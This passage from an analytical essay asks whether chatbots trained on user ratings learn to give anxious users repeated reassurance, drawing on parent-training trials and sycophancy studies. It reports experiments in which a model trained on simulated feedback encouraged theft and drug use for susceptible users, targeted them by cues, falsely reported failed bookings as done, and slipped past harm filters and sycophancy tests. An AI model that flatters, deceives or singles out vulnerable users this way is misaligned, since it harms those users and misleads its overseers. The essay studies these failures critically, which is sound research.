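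Timing might settle this. Schooling Frontier reports that accommodation fell steadily over the 12 weeks with SPACE, while about 65 percent of the fall with CBT came in the second half. According to the post, the researchers think that with SPACE the parents changed first and the children followed. But the trial measured accommodation only three times, and mothers and children reported different timing. In Zilcha-Mano and colleagues' data from the same trial, with both treatments combined, about a third of the total fall came in the first half according to the mothers and about three-quarters according to the children.

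The theory needs evidence of mediation, meaning that the treatment reduces anxiety by reducing accommodation. MedPath's *Explanatory Clinical Trial of a Novel Parent Intervention for Childhood Anxiety (SPACE)*, a registry entry for the main trial, lists changed parental responses as a proposed mediator. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues came nearest to testing for mediation, by using accommodation at one point in the trial to predict anxiety at the next. If accommodation drives anxiety, higher accommodation should predict more anxiety later.

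They instead found that later anxiety was higher when mother and child agreed that accommodation was moderate than when they agreed that it was high or low. When the treatments were analyzed separately, this pattern was significant only for SPACE in mothers' ratings of anxiety, and only for CBT in children's. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest that agreeing on a high level makes it obvious to everyone that something has to change. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it implies that high accommodation at the start of treatment is a good sign.

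Reducing accommodation may have helped, but SPACE also teaches parents supportive responses, and the parents may also become calmer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare parents who learn only the responses with parents who also stop accommodating.

### Shorter versions and newer trials

Later studies have mostly tested whether SPACE can work with less therapist time. In *Randomized trial comparing standard versus light intensity parent training for anxious youth*, Storch, Guzick and colleagues (2024) assigned the families of 68 young people with anxiety or OCD to either 12 video sessions or a book and four sessions. The response rate was 70 percent in the full version and 68 percent in the light version. Young people in the light version rated themselves as more anxious at the end of treatment, but the difference was no longer significant a month later.

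Changes in family accommodation were associated with the child's anxiety after treatment, and Storch and colleagues treat accommodation as a primary mechanism of the improvement. But the association at the end of treatment is equally consistent with the child's improvement leading the family to accommodate less. This trial also had no untreated group. Lebowitz and Shimshoni, who worked on both this trial and the main one, disclose income from books and training workshops on SPACE. Such income is common for people who develop a therapy, and it is a reason to want trials by others.

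A single online session can change what parents report doing. Sung, Mumper and Schleider (2021), in *Empowering Anxious Parents to Manage Child Avoidance Behaviors*, recruited 301 anxious parents of children aged 4 to 10 through Facebook. All of them got a list of resources, and half also got a 20-to-30-minute program that explained accommodation and helped them write a plan for encouraging brave behavior. Two weeks later, parents given the program reported a fall in accommodation 0.61 standard deviations larger than the other parents did. The study did not measure the children's anxiety at that point because it was testing only whether the program changed the parents. Parents who have just learned that accommodation is bad for children may also report less of it than they do. The paper's description of how missing scores were filled in suggests that around 60 percent of parents had no accommodation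 score at follow-up.

de la Fontaine, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-SPACE*, tried SPACE in video groups at a public hospital clinic. Of 75 parents who enrolled, 17 dropped out within the first three sessions. Among the 50 mothers with usable data, ratings of the child's anxiety fell from 31 to 23 on a scale where 25 or more counts as clinically significant. The children's own ratings fell only from 30 to 26. Without a control group, even the smaller improvement might have happened anyway, and the gap between the two ratings suggests that taking part in the treatment colored how the mothers saw their children.

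ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brain Response Associated With Parent-based Treatment for Childhood Anxiety Disorders* describes a Yale trial that offers a better comparison. The trial first compares SPACE with a parent education program of the same length and with the same amount of therapist contact, and then with CBT. According to the registry site Syfrah (2018), the trial ended in March 2024 and its results went online in April 2026. Those results are a good starting point for judging whether SPACE does more than give parents someone to talk to. A similar comparison for adolescents has been under way since November 2025, according to another Syfrah entry.

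Much less of this evidence comes from adults, who make up most of a chatbot's users. Kobayashi, Kanie and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Family-Based Treatment for OCD in Japan*, assigned 18 adults with OCD to their usual care or to usual care plus a program that taught a relative not to accommodate. Symptoms and accommodation both fell steeply in the program group, and five of its nine patients responded. But those patients also had 16 sessions of exposure therapy, which is effective for OCD even without relatives' help.

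### From a parent to a chatbot

The trials weaken the objection that a less reassuring chatbot must do harm when it declines to answer an anxious person again. Most of the children in the main trial improved while their parents were doing roughly that. But the parents replaced the accommodation they withdrew with support, so the result doesn't support a chatbot that simply refuses.

Parents also know their child. The parents of the girl who fears being sick know that she is healthy and that she asked last night and the night before. SPACE also begins with a diagnosis, and parents spend weeks charting what they do before they change any of it. A chatbot often has only the user's current message. A teaching case from SODP, a learning collaborative on patients' use of AI, describes a 17-year-old with OCD who fears skin cancer and has a significant family history. School staff noticed his anxiety,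 and his parents noticed that he kept inspecting his skin and asking for reassurance. A chatbot could learn about the family history from a single question about a mole, and that history is a good reason to answer, but it would learn nothing about his OCD or what the adults around him had noticed. ADAA, an association for anxiety and depression, reports from clinicians' discussions that an exchange with an AI that is harmless for one person may be risky for another, and that chatbots don't understand the condition a user may have.

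In SPACE, parents reduce accommodation according to a plan they have agreed to and the child has been told about. When a developer retrains a model to reassure less, users may discover the change through an unexplained refusal in the middle of a bad night. A chatbot could in principle do better than SPACE here, because an adult user can agree to the plan personally, whereas the child only gets a letter. For example, a user could ask the chatbot on a calm afternoon to stop answering their repeated questions about a mole.

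The girl's mother is also still in the house after she declines to answer, so she can see whether her daughter falls asleep and change the plan if it goes badly. A chatbot gets no information once the user stops typing. The user can also ask another chatbot within seconds, and then the first chatbot's restraint has changed little except the source of the reassurance. A child has fewer places to turn, although one parent can give the reassurance that the other withheld.

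All the children in the main trial had an anxiety disorder, but most people who ask a chatbot a worried question do not. *Evaluating a program to prevent anxiety in children of anxious parents* followed 277 children without an anxiety disorder, whose parents took either a six-session group program or a self-help version, and found no significant difference between the groups after a year. The program was not SPACE, but the result is a reason to doubt that what helps clinically anxious children will help everyone. This matters more for a chatbot than for a parent changing one habit with one child, because a new reward changes a model's answers to millions of people, including those for whom a second answer would have been harmless.

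Children's reactions are perhaps the most useful detail in this research for training on approval. SPACE prepares parents for their child's anger and distress when they stop accommodating, and the questionnaire has items about these reactions. A parent who went by the child's reaction on the first evening would give up. Yet Lebowitz and colleagues report high satisfaction with the treatment, and according to Newswise, the children were satisfied too. They were judging 12 weeks of treatment, and families who dropped out may have felt differently, but this suggests that a rating could be negative on the first evening and positive in the last week.

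## Do user ratings favor accommodating answers?

A chatbot trained on user ratings learns from immediate reactions, much like a child's protest on the first evening of SPACE, so it matters which answers people rate high or low. Researchers have mostly studied this with people who want advice about a quarrel, an opinion or a piece of writing. Those people tend to rate a chatbot higher when it takes their side than when it disagrees, but the size of the preference depends a lot on which answer the agreeable one is compared with.

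### Taking the user's side

The best-known experiments come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done 49 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

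Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how people respond to such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers two of the three experiments, with 1,604 participants.

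After the live chat, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants felt 62 and 43 percent more in the right and were 28 and 21 percent less willing to make amends.

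One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied the style of the reply, giving some participants a warm, informal reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no reliable difference to the quality ratings, which suggests that people were rewarding the endorsement and not just a friendly tone. They also didn't seem to notice the flattery. According to the earlier version of the paper, participants described the endorsing model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

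These experiments had no neutral condition. Participants heard either that they had behaved well or that they had behaved badly, so their ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a preference for endorsement. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as implied approval. The missing condition is the important one for reassurance, because a supportive reply doesn't criticize anyone.

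### When the alternative is neutral

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both AIs had the same instructions on tone and format. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one or the other. Those who got the sycophantic AI rated it higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for recognizing their strengths (0.73) and for giving them certainty (0.39), but not significantly higher for information and practical advice.

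In another study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Even after trying all three, a small majority (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

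The certainty result is the closest of these to reassurance, since people with health anxiety usually want certainty. It is also one of the less stable results. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI kept finding the conversations more helpful and feeling better after them than those with the neutral AI, but they were no more certain of their views. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

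In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues measured somewhat different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but part of the harm they found may depend on comparing an AI that endorses users with one that criticizes them.

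*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, the ordinary version, had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accurate version answered correctly 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

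In two studies, about 400 people either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it looks more like people penalized disagreement than rewarded flattery.

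If ratings of anxious conversations work the same way, a supportive reply's rating would depend largely on how the reply comes across. Someone who asks about the mole again might take "I think you can get through this evening without going over it" as understanding or as a refusal. None of these experiments included such a reply.

### Thumbs on real conversations

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying them, and most are not in any distress. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at how people use and rate Anthropic's Claude. They were interested in what they call disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation leaves the user with distorted beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect the user's own values. They divided it into three kinds:

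| Kind | A moderate case | A severe case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life |

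The study measured how common this is in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from none to severe. On a test set, over 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 5 percent of conversations on health and wellness and about 8 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle.

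The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions, collected over about a year, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it isn't just because people rate some subjects, such as coding help, more harshly than others, such as personal advice.

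The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the thumbs-up rate was still above average. It was well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values, and these users had often expressed regret. So users do rate a bad answer lower if they discover the harm before rating it, but the mole user's worry returns only after the rating.

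Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Their grades for reality distortion would also miss repeated reassurance, as sycophancy tests do, because each reply is accurate. They separately graded conversations for reliance on the AI, counting habitual checking as a mild sign, but they compared user ratings only for the three kinds in the table.

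### What preference models have favored

A bias in users' thumbs ratings affects training only if it gets into the reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used best-of-N sampling, which selects the answer that the preference model scores highest out of N. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that the preference model favors.

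If the preference model strongly favored disempowering answers, they should have become more common as N grew, but their frequency changed little. The grader that labeled the answers was inconsistent, which could hide a small effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that answers that get a thumbs-up from users will also score well with a preference model.

An older study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), also had mixed results. It used 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though even the strongest features shifted the probability of a choice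 by only about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The researchers then optimized answers against the preference model used for Claude 2. Best-of-N sampling reduced two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with a wrong answer the user had suggested and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, repeating the mistake about the poem became more common, as did praising work the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't have been its only cause. The same preference model could therefore increase or decrease a behavior, depending on the starting model and the training method.

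Another of their experiments is more relevant to supportive replies. For 266 common misconceptions, it compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two truthful ones, one that only said the user was wrong and one that also explained why. The preference model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers had given the agreeing answers an advantage by picking each from 4,096 attempts with the help of another preference model. Still, the difference between the two corrections suggests that a study comparing reassurance with a curt refusal could find a large preference for reassurance that would mostly disappear if the alternative were a well-written supportive reply.

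### Users who complain

Some people object to agreeable chatbots. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They estimated that 9.5 percent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and about 10 percent was positive. These estimates are rough because they come from counting emotional words. Many complaints were about gushing opening lines, but people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirmation and found it useful.

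In one Reddit post, an anxious user complained that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics on request, although looking at them was part of the user's spiral, and then offered to find more. The user clearly disapproved of the accommodating answer, at least in hindsight, but we can't tell from the post whether they would have pressed thumbs-down when the statistics appeared.

### The study nobody seems to have done

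All of this research measures endorsement, agreement, distorted judgment or delegation. No published study appears to have compared anxious people's ratings of reassuring replies with their ratings of good supportive ones.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, come closest to answering this question. They collected nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post in three styles, its default, a close friend's and a therapist's. They then coded the answers separately for soothing (comfort and validation), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's interpretation of events or of other people). Both the friend and therapist styles had more soothing than the default, but the friend style had more endorsing and less reframing, while the therapist style had less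 endorsing and more reframing.

Ninety-four ordinary adults then rated some of the answers without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist 2.78, a negligible difference. This is fairly good news for supportive replies, because people didn't mark the therapist down for declining to take the writer's side. But when Chi and colleagues asked them to spot endorsement directly, they missed 40 percent of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings to catch bad answers. The adults were also judging replies to someone else's distress rather than their own.

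*Moodie* (2026), a small survey on fear of missing out, showed people a comforting reply and a practical one. One participant preferred comfort when overwhelmed and practical suggestions when calmer, which suggests that the same person might rate a supportive reply differently depending on how they feel.

Anxious users might also rate reassurance lower than expected. Reassurance did not reliably relieve the people with health anxiety whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed, and a user who still doubts an answer may not give it a thumbs-up. A company that trains on approval therefore has to check its own data to see how its users rate reassurance.

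### How to run the check

The audit starts with a sample of messages in which users ask about a specific fear, such as an illness, an unlocked door or a partner's feelings. Clinicians should set aside messages that contain new information, such as a mole that has begun to bleed, then mark each remaining message as a first request or a repeat. Identifying repeats requires access to users' earlier chats, so the users have to consent.

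Next, coders label the replies without seeing the ratings. They mark reassurance and support separately, yes or no, because one reply can offer both. Replies marked no on both are labeled "neither", a mixed group that needs finer labels. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), which argues that chatbots are too cautious about health, has a useful set of tags for replies to health worries. The tags separate direct reassurance from acknowledging that a risk is low, and also cover advising the user to monitor symptoms, dwelling on "what if" scenarios, recommending an unnecessary medical visit and refusing to answer. Advice to monitor symptoms deserves particular attention because it can encourage checking without sounding like reassurance.

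Coders should label each reply rather than the whole conversation because, as *Can I Trust My Body?* points out, one exchange can move from explanation to reassurance to triage as the user adds details. Coders will also disagree, as Chi and colleagues' two trained raters did. They agreed well on soothing (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately on endorsement (0.40). Auditors should measure agreement on a pilot batch and tighten the definitions before relying on the labels. A language model can then label the rest, with its labels regularly checked against the clinicians' labels.

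The simplest analysis compares the share of thumbs-up for reassuring and supportive replies in the log. It is worth doing, but a model may reassure people with mild worries and offer support to those who are already upset, in which case the ratings reflect the users and not the replies. A sound comparison needs different replies to the same message. Where a company already shows some users two answers side by side, it may have suitable pairs. Otherwise it can write them, and a set of four covers the important contrasts. For the mole user's second request, they might be:

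| | Doesn't reassure | Reassures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't support | "I can't assess moles. Please ask a doctor." | "It's still very unlikely to be cancer." |
| Supports | "This fear keeps coming back, and that's exhausting. I think you can leave the question alone tonight." | "This fear keeps coming back, and that's exhausting. It's still very unlikely to be cancer." |

Unlike these examples, the replies in a real test should be similar in length and warmth. Editors can make them about the same length and even out their warmth using ratings from people who don't know the study's purpose. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist grew from 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations, and the difference in soothing was no longer reliable. A clinician should also check that every reply is accurate and safe, since people might otherwise prefer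 the reassuring one because it contains fewer mistakes.

Some differences will remain, and the method from Sharma, Tong and colleagues can account for them. It estimates the probability that people choose answer A over answer B as

σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … ),

where σ is the same function as in the preference model's loss. Each φ stands for one feature. It is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. The audit needs weights for reassurance, support, warmth, length and accuracy, plus an extra weight for reassurance that applies only to repeated requests.

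The extra weight matters most, because it measures how much people's preference for reassurance changes after they have received it. Suppose reassurance has a weight of 0.5. If two replies to a first request differ only in that A reassures and B does not, people choose A 62 percent of the time. This is no cause for concern, because a first request deserves an answer. If the extra weight is zero, they choose A just as often on the tenth request. If it is −0.5, they no longer favor reassurance once they have had it.

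The raters should include anxious people judging replies to their own worries. Researchers can identify them with a short health anxiety questionnaire and compare their choices with those of the company's usual annotators. If the true split is 60 to 40, about 200 independent choices will usually be enough to detect it, while a split of 55 to 45 would require nearly 800. First requests and repeat requests each need this many choices.

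The company can also run the same pairs through its preference model, which takes minutes and involves no anxious users. The model should score each pair twice, once with only the latest message and once with the earlier requests and answers included. If the reassuring reply leads by the same margin both times, the repetition isn't affecting how strongly the model prefers it.

If anxious people who keep asking for reassurance still prefer it to a good supportive reply, their approval does favor accommodation, and better writing won't fix that. If they prefer reassurance only to a curt refusal, the company mainly needs better supportive replies, and user ratings might even help it find them.

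### What can go wrong with the ratings

Few users rate replies, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 50 percent of the ratings for one kind of reply are thumbs-up, and 55 percent for another. Detecting that difference takes about 1,600 ratings of each kind. If users rate one reply in a thousand, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, the comparison requires 1.6 million reassuring replies and 1.6 million supportive ones, all to anxious users.

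Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the bias that arises when some users are more likely to rate than others. Suppose 1,000 people get a reassuring reply, 1,000 get a supportive one, and 600 in each group are pleased. Suppose also that sudden relief makes people more likely to press a button, so 2 percent of those pleased by reassurance leave a thumbs-up, compared with 1 percent of those pleased by support. In both groups, 1 percent of the displeased leave a thumbs-down. Reassurance then gets 12 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 75 percent positive, while support gets 6 and 4, or 60 percent, even though both replies pleased the same number of people. A company can detect this bias by asking a random sample of users for a rating and trying to get an answer from nearly all of them.

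The mix of people who rate can also change over time. In the Claude ratings, signs of vulnerability became much more common over the year, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, more open about it or more likely to rate. An audit that compares spring ratings of one model with autumn ratings of another could mistake such a shift for an effect of the model.

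People who seek reassurance repeatedly also submit more ratings. Someone who asks about a mole 20 times and rates every answer counts as much as 20 people who each ask and rate once. An audit should therefore weight each user equally, then repeat the analysis with each rating weighted equally. Comparing the two results would show how much heavy users affect the training signal.

Mixing first requests with repeats can produce a preference out of nothing. In this invented example, users like both kinds of reply equally well, but they are less happy in general when they have to ask again:

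| | Reassuring replies | Thumbs-up | Supportive replies | Thumbs-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First requests | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Repeated requests | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All requests | 110 | 82 (75%) | 90 | 48 (53%) |

In the bottom row, users appear to strongly prefer reassurance, but only because the model mostly reassured people the first time and mostly supported them later. Supportive replies will look worse in a combined average as a chatbot gets better at saving them for repeated requests.

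## What a model learns when trained on user ratings

An audit can show that anxious users rate reassurance highly, but not how training on those ratings changes a model. A small preference for reassurance could grow over many rounds of training, or other rewards could cancel it. The most detailed experiment on this used simulated users, which are language models that play the user and report reactions. The trained model learned to treat a small group of these users very differently from everyone else.

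### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. They placed it in four settings. In one, therapy-talk, users tell a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger, and are tempted to give in to it. In the others, users try to book something through a tool that fails, ask whether to try something risky, or express a political opinion.

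Training went in rounds:

1. The model answered a fresh batch of opening messages, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. No message came up twice, so the model had to learn habits that worked across users.
2. A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and dropped the rest. With 160 conversations per environment, the usual number, that left ten of each.
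4. They updated the model on those labels and began again, until the ratings stopped rising.

The update used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to produce answers labeled good and less likely to produce those labeled bad. KTO needs only separate labeled answers, while a preference model needs pairs of answers to the same prompt.

The labels are relative, so some answers always rank in the top sixteenth, even if every answer in the batch is sensible. This helps explain how a well-behaved model could go wrong. If the user likes encouragement, the slightly more encouraging answers get the thumbs-up, the next batch is slightly more encouraging, and the process repeats.

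In the basic version of therapy-talk, all the simulated users liked having their bad ideas affirmed. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged violence, theft and drug use. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell for gambling money. The trained model called the plan clever, described it as a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the booking setting, the model learned to say that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful under the same training.

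### When only a few users are susceptible

Most people would not reward a therapist for recommending theft. Williams and colleagues therefore ran therapy-talk again with a mixed population, in which a minority rated harmful encouragement highly and everyone else preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. The notes suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made up their own minds.

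Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to pick them out. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. That is the best strategy for a model rewarded only for high ratings, since it pleases both groups.

After training the model with 10 percent susceptible users, the researchers gave it two versions of the same restaurant owner, who was three days off methamphetamine, exhausted and afraid of losing his job. Only the character traits in the notes differed. The model told the dependent version to take a small hit, and told the other that he could get through the week without it.

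The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. Follow-up experiments used equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one version, the notes for the two groups differed only in the user's favorite color, and the model learned to target people who liked red. Another version had no notes and identical opening messages, so the model could learn about the user only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

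Repeatedly seeking reassurance is a much stronger cue than a favorite color. The user worried about a mole has asked the same question before, and a chatbot that remembers earlier chats has a record of it. That memory would let the chatbot recognize the repeated question and offer support, but it could also let the chatbot learn that this user gives a thumbs-up for "still very unlikely to be cancer."

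### Why an average hides it

Suppose that half of all ratings are thumbs-up. A new version of the model raises the share to 90 percent among 2 percent of users, and nothing changes for anyone else. If everyone rates equally often, the overall share becomes

0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 90% = 50.8%.

A 40-point jump in the small group raises the average by 0.8 points. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 61,000 ratings of each version to detect that. If it detected the change, it would see a slight improvement, because the people being harmed give higher ratings. A drop of 0.8 points among the other 98 percent would cancel the change.

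About 20 ratings of each version would be enough to detect the jump if the company looked at the small group alone, but it would have to know which group to look at. For reassurance, an obvious candidate is users who have already asked about the same worry.

Standard tests missed the change too. Williams and colleagues ran a toxic language test and two sycophancy tests from Sharma, Tong and colleagues on their trained models. One sycophancy test measures whether a model agrees with quiz answers the user suggests, and the other measures whether it gives more praise to work the user likes. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 percent of the users in therapy-talk were susceptible, there was no difference in scores.

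The harmful habits could spread. A model that had learned to nudge people into risky choices also lied about failed bookings, which nobody had trained it to do. The tests missed the habits because the tests included no users like the ones the model had learned to target. An AI judge could spot the blatant cases when it read replies to messages like those used in training. Only the developer has those messages, so an outside auditor can't easily run this check.

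### Two safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. The therapy chatbot stayed about as harmful even when safety data made up three quarters of the data. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, however, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

Before training, they also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove any it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter failed to remove these conversations, even though it was explicitly instructed to look for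 deception and was given the error messages hidden from the user.

The therapy-talk result is odder because the model learned harmful habits from conversations that had passed the filter and looked mostly harmless. Training can apparently reinforce a tendency that is barely visible in any single example.

That is discouraging for reassurance, where even the extreme case looks harmless to a filter that reads one conversation at a time.

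Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers used a prompt that pushed the model very hard to explain its motives, so the reasoning it wrote may not reflect how it arrived at its answers.

### What simulated users leave open

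The experiment tests what training does once users prefer bad answers. It can't show that real people reward such answers, because the researchers wrote that preference into the simulation. In the overspending scenario, for example, they specified that a susceptible user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend." They also specified that users hate replies that refuse to engage or feel scripted.

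Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the result still matters if a small share of real users would reward harmful answers. That seems a modest assumption for reassurance, since people with OCD say it relieves them. But the experiment differs from a commercial chatbot in several other ways.

Ratings were the only reward, except in the runs that mixed in safety data. Companies usually combine several rewards, and one for accuracy or safety would have penalized the advice to steal medication.

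The ratings also came directly from a simulated user whose instructions specified what that user liked. A company has to train a predictor on scattered reactions, and a model can learn to target a group only if the predictor has learned that the group likes different answers. Whether the predictor can learn this depends partly on the amount of data. Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor at Meta on about 100,000 hearts. If 2 percent of those came from susceptible users, the predictor would have 2,000 examples, which might be enough if the conversations contained clear cues.

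Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the models grew no more harmful than those trained on short conversations. No simulated user came back an hour later with the same worry, so the experiment did not directly test for a reassurance loop.

Paid annotators offer some protection against targeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users do the rating, their messages give the model a good deal of information about them. In the newsletter post *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

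### What happened with real users

Two reports from Meta found that reward models trained on real people's reactions learned to reward things nobody had intended. Neither report repeats the targeting experiment, because neither compares susceptible users with others.

In Han and colleagues' study, the model trained with the heavier weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. With the lighter weight, the score fell by 4 percent. The tone also became more cheerful. Under the heavier weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent, and the model sometimes said it turn after turn to users who weren't leaving. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as others to get a heart in the training data, because people tend to leave hearts as they wrap up a conversation. Both heart-trained models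 asked about half as many follow-up questions as the untrained version.

Training on user approval increased hearts the most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of conversation where people express their feelings.

In one published example that comes close to reassurance, a user says the day is going badly. The ordinary model offers sympathy and asks, "What's on your mind?" The higher-scoring reply drops the question, tells the user that "tough times are temporary, and things can improve," and lists some resources. This is only one example, picked because the scores differed so much, but the change is in the direction critics of approval training would predict.

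Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters, found similar flaws in their thumbs-up predictor. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored those questions too low. It also favored pleasantries at the end of a chat and gave too much weight to how happy the user already seemed. The team therefore did not use it as a direct reward.

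These flaws matter for anxious users even if nobody rates reassurance too highly. Asking "Has anything changed since you last asked?" separates a new symptom from a repeated worry, but a thumbs-up predictor of this kind would give that question a lower score. Reassurance tends to end a conversation with the user feeling grateful, which is when people press thumbs-up. A supportive reply leaves the user's question open, so the user may well stay to argue.

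Researchers have also started to test for manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the US, the UK and India talked with AI about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behavior change. Tests like these suit the problem better than a quiz about sycophancy, though an average over participants could still hide effects on a few of them.

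### The GPT-4o update

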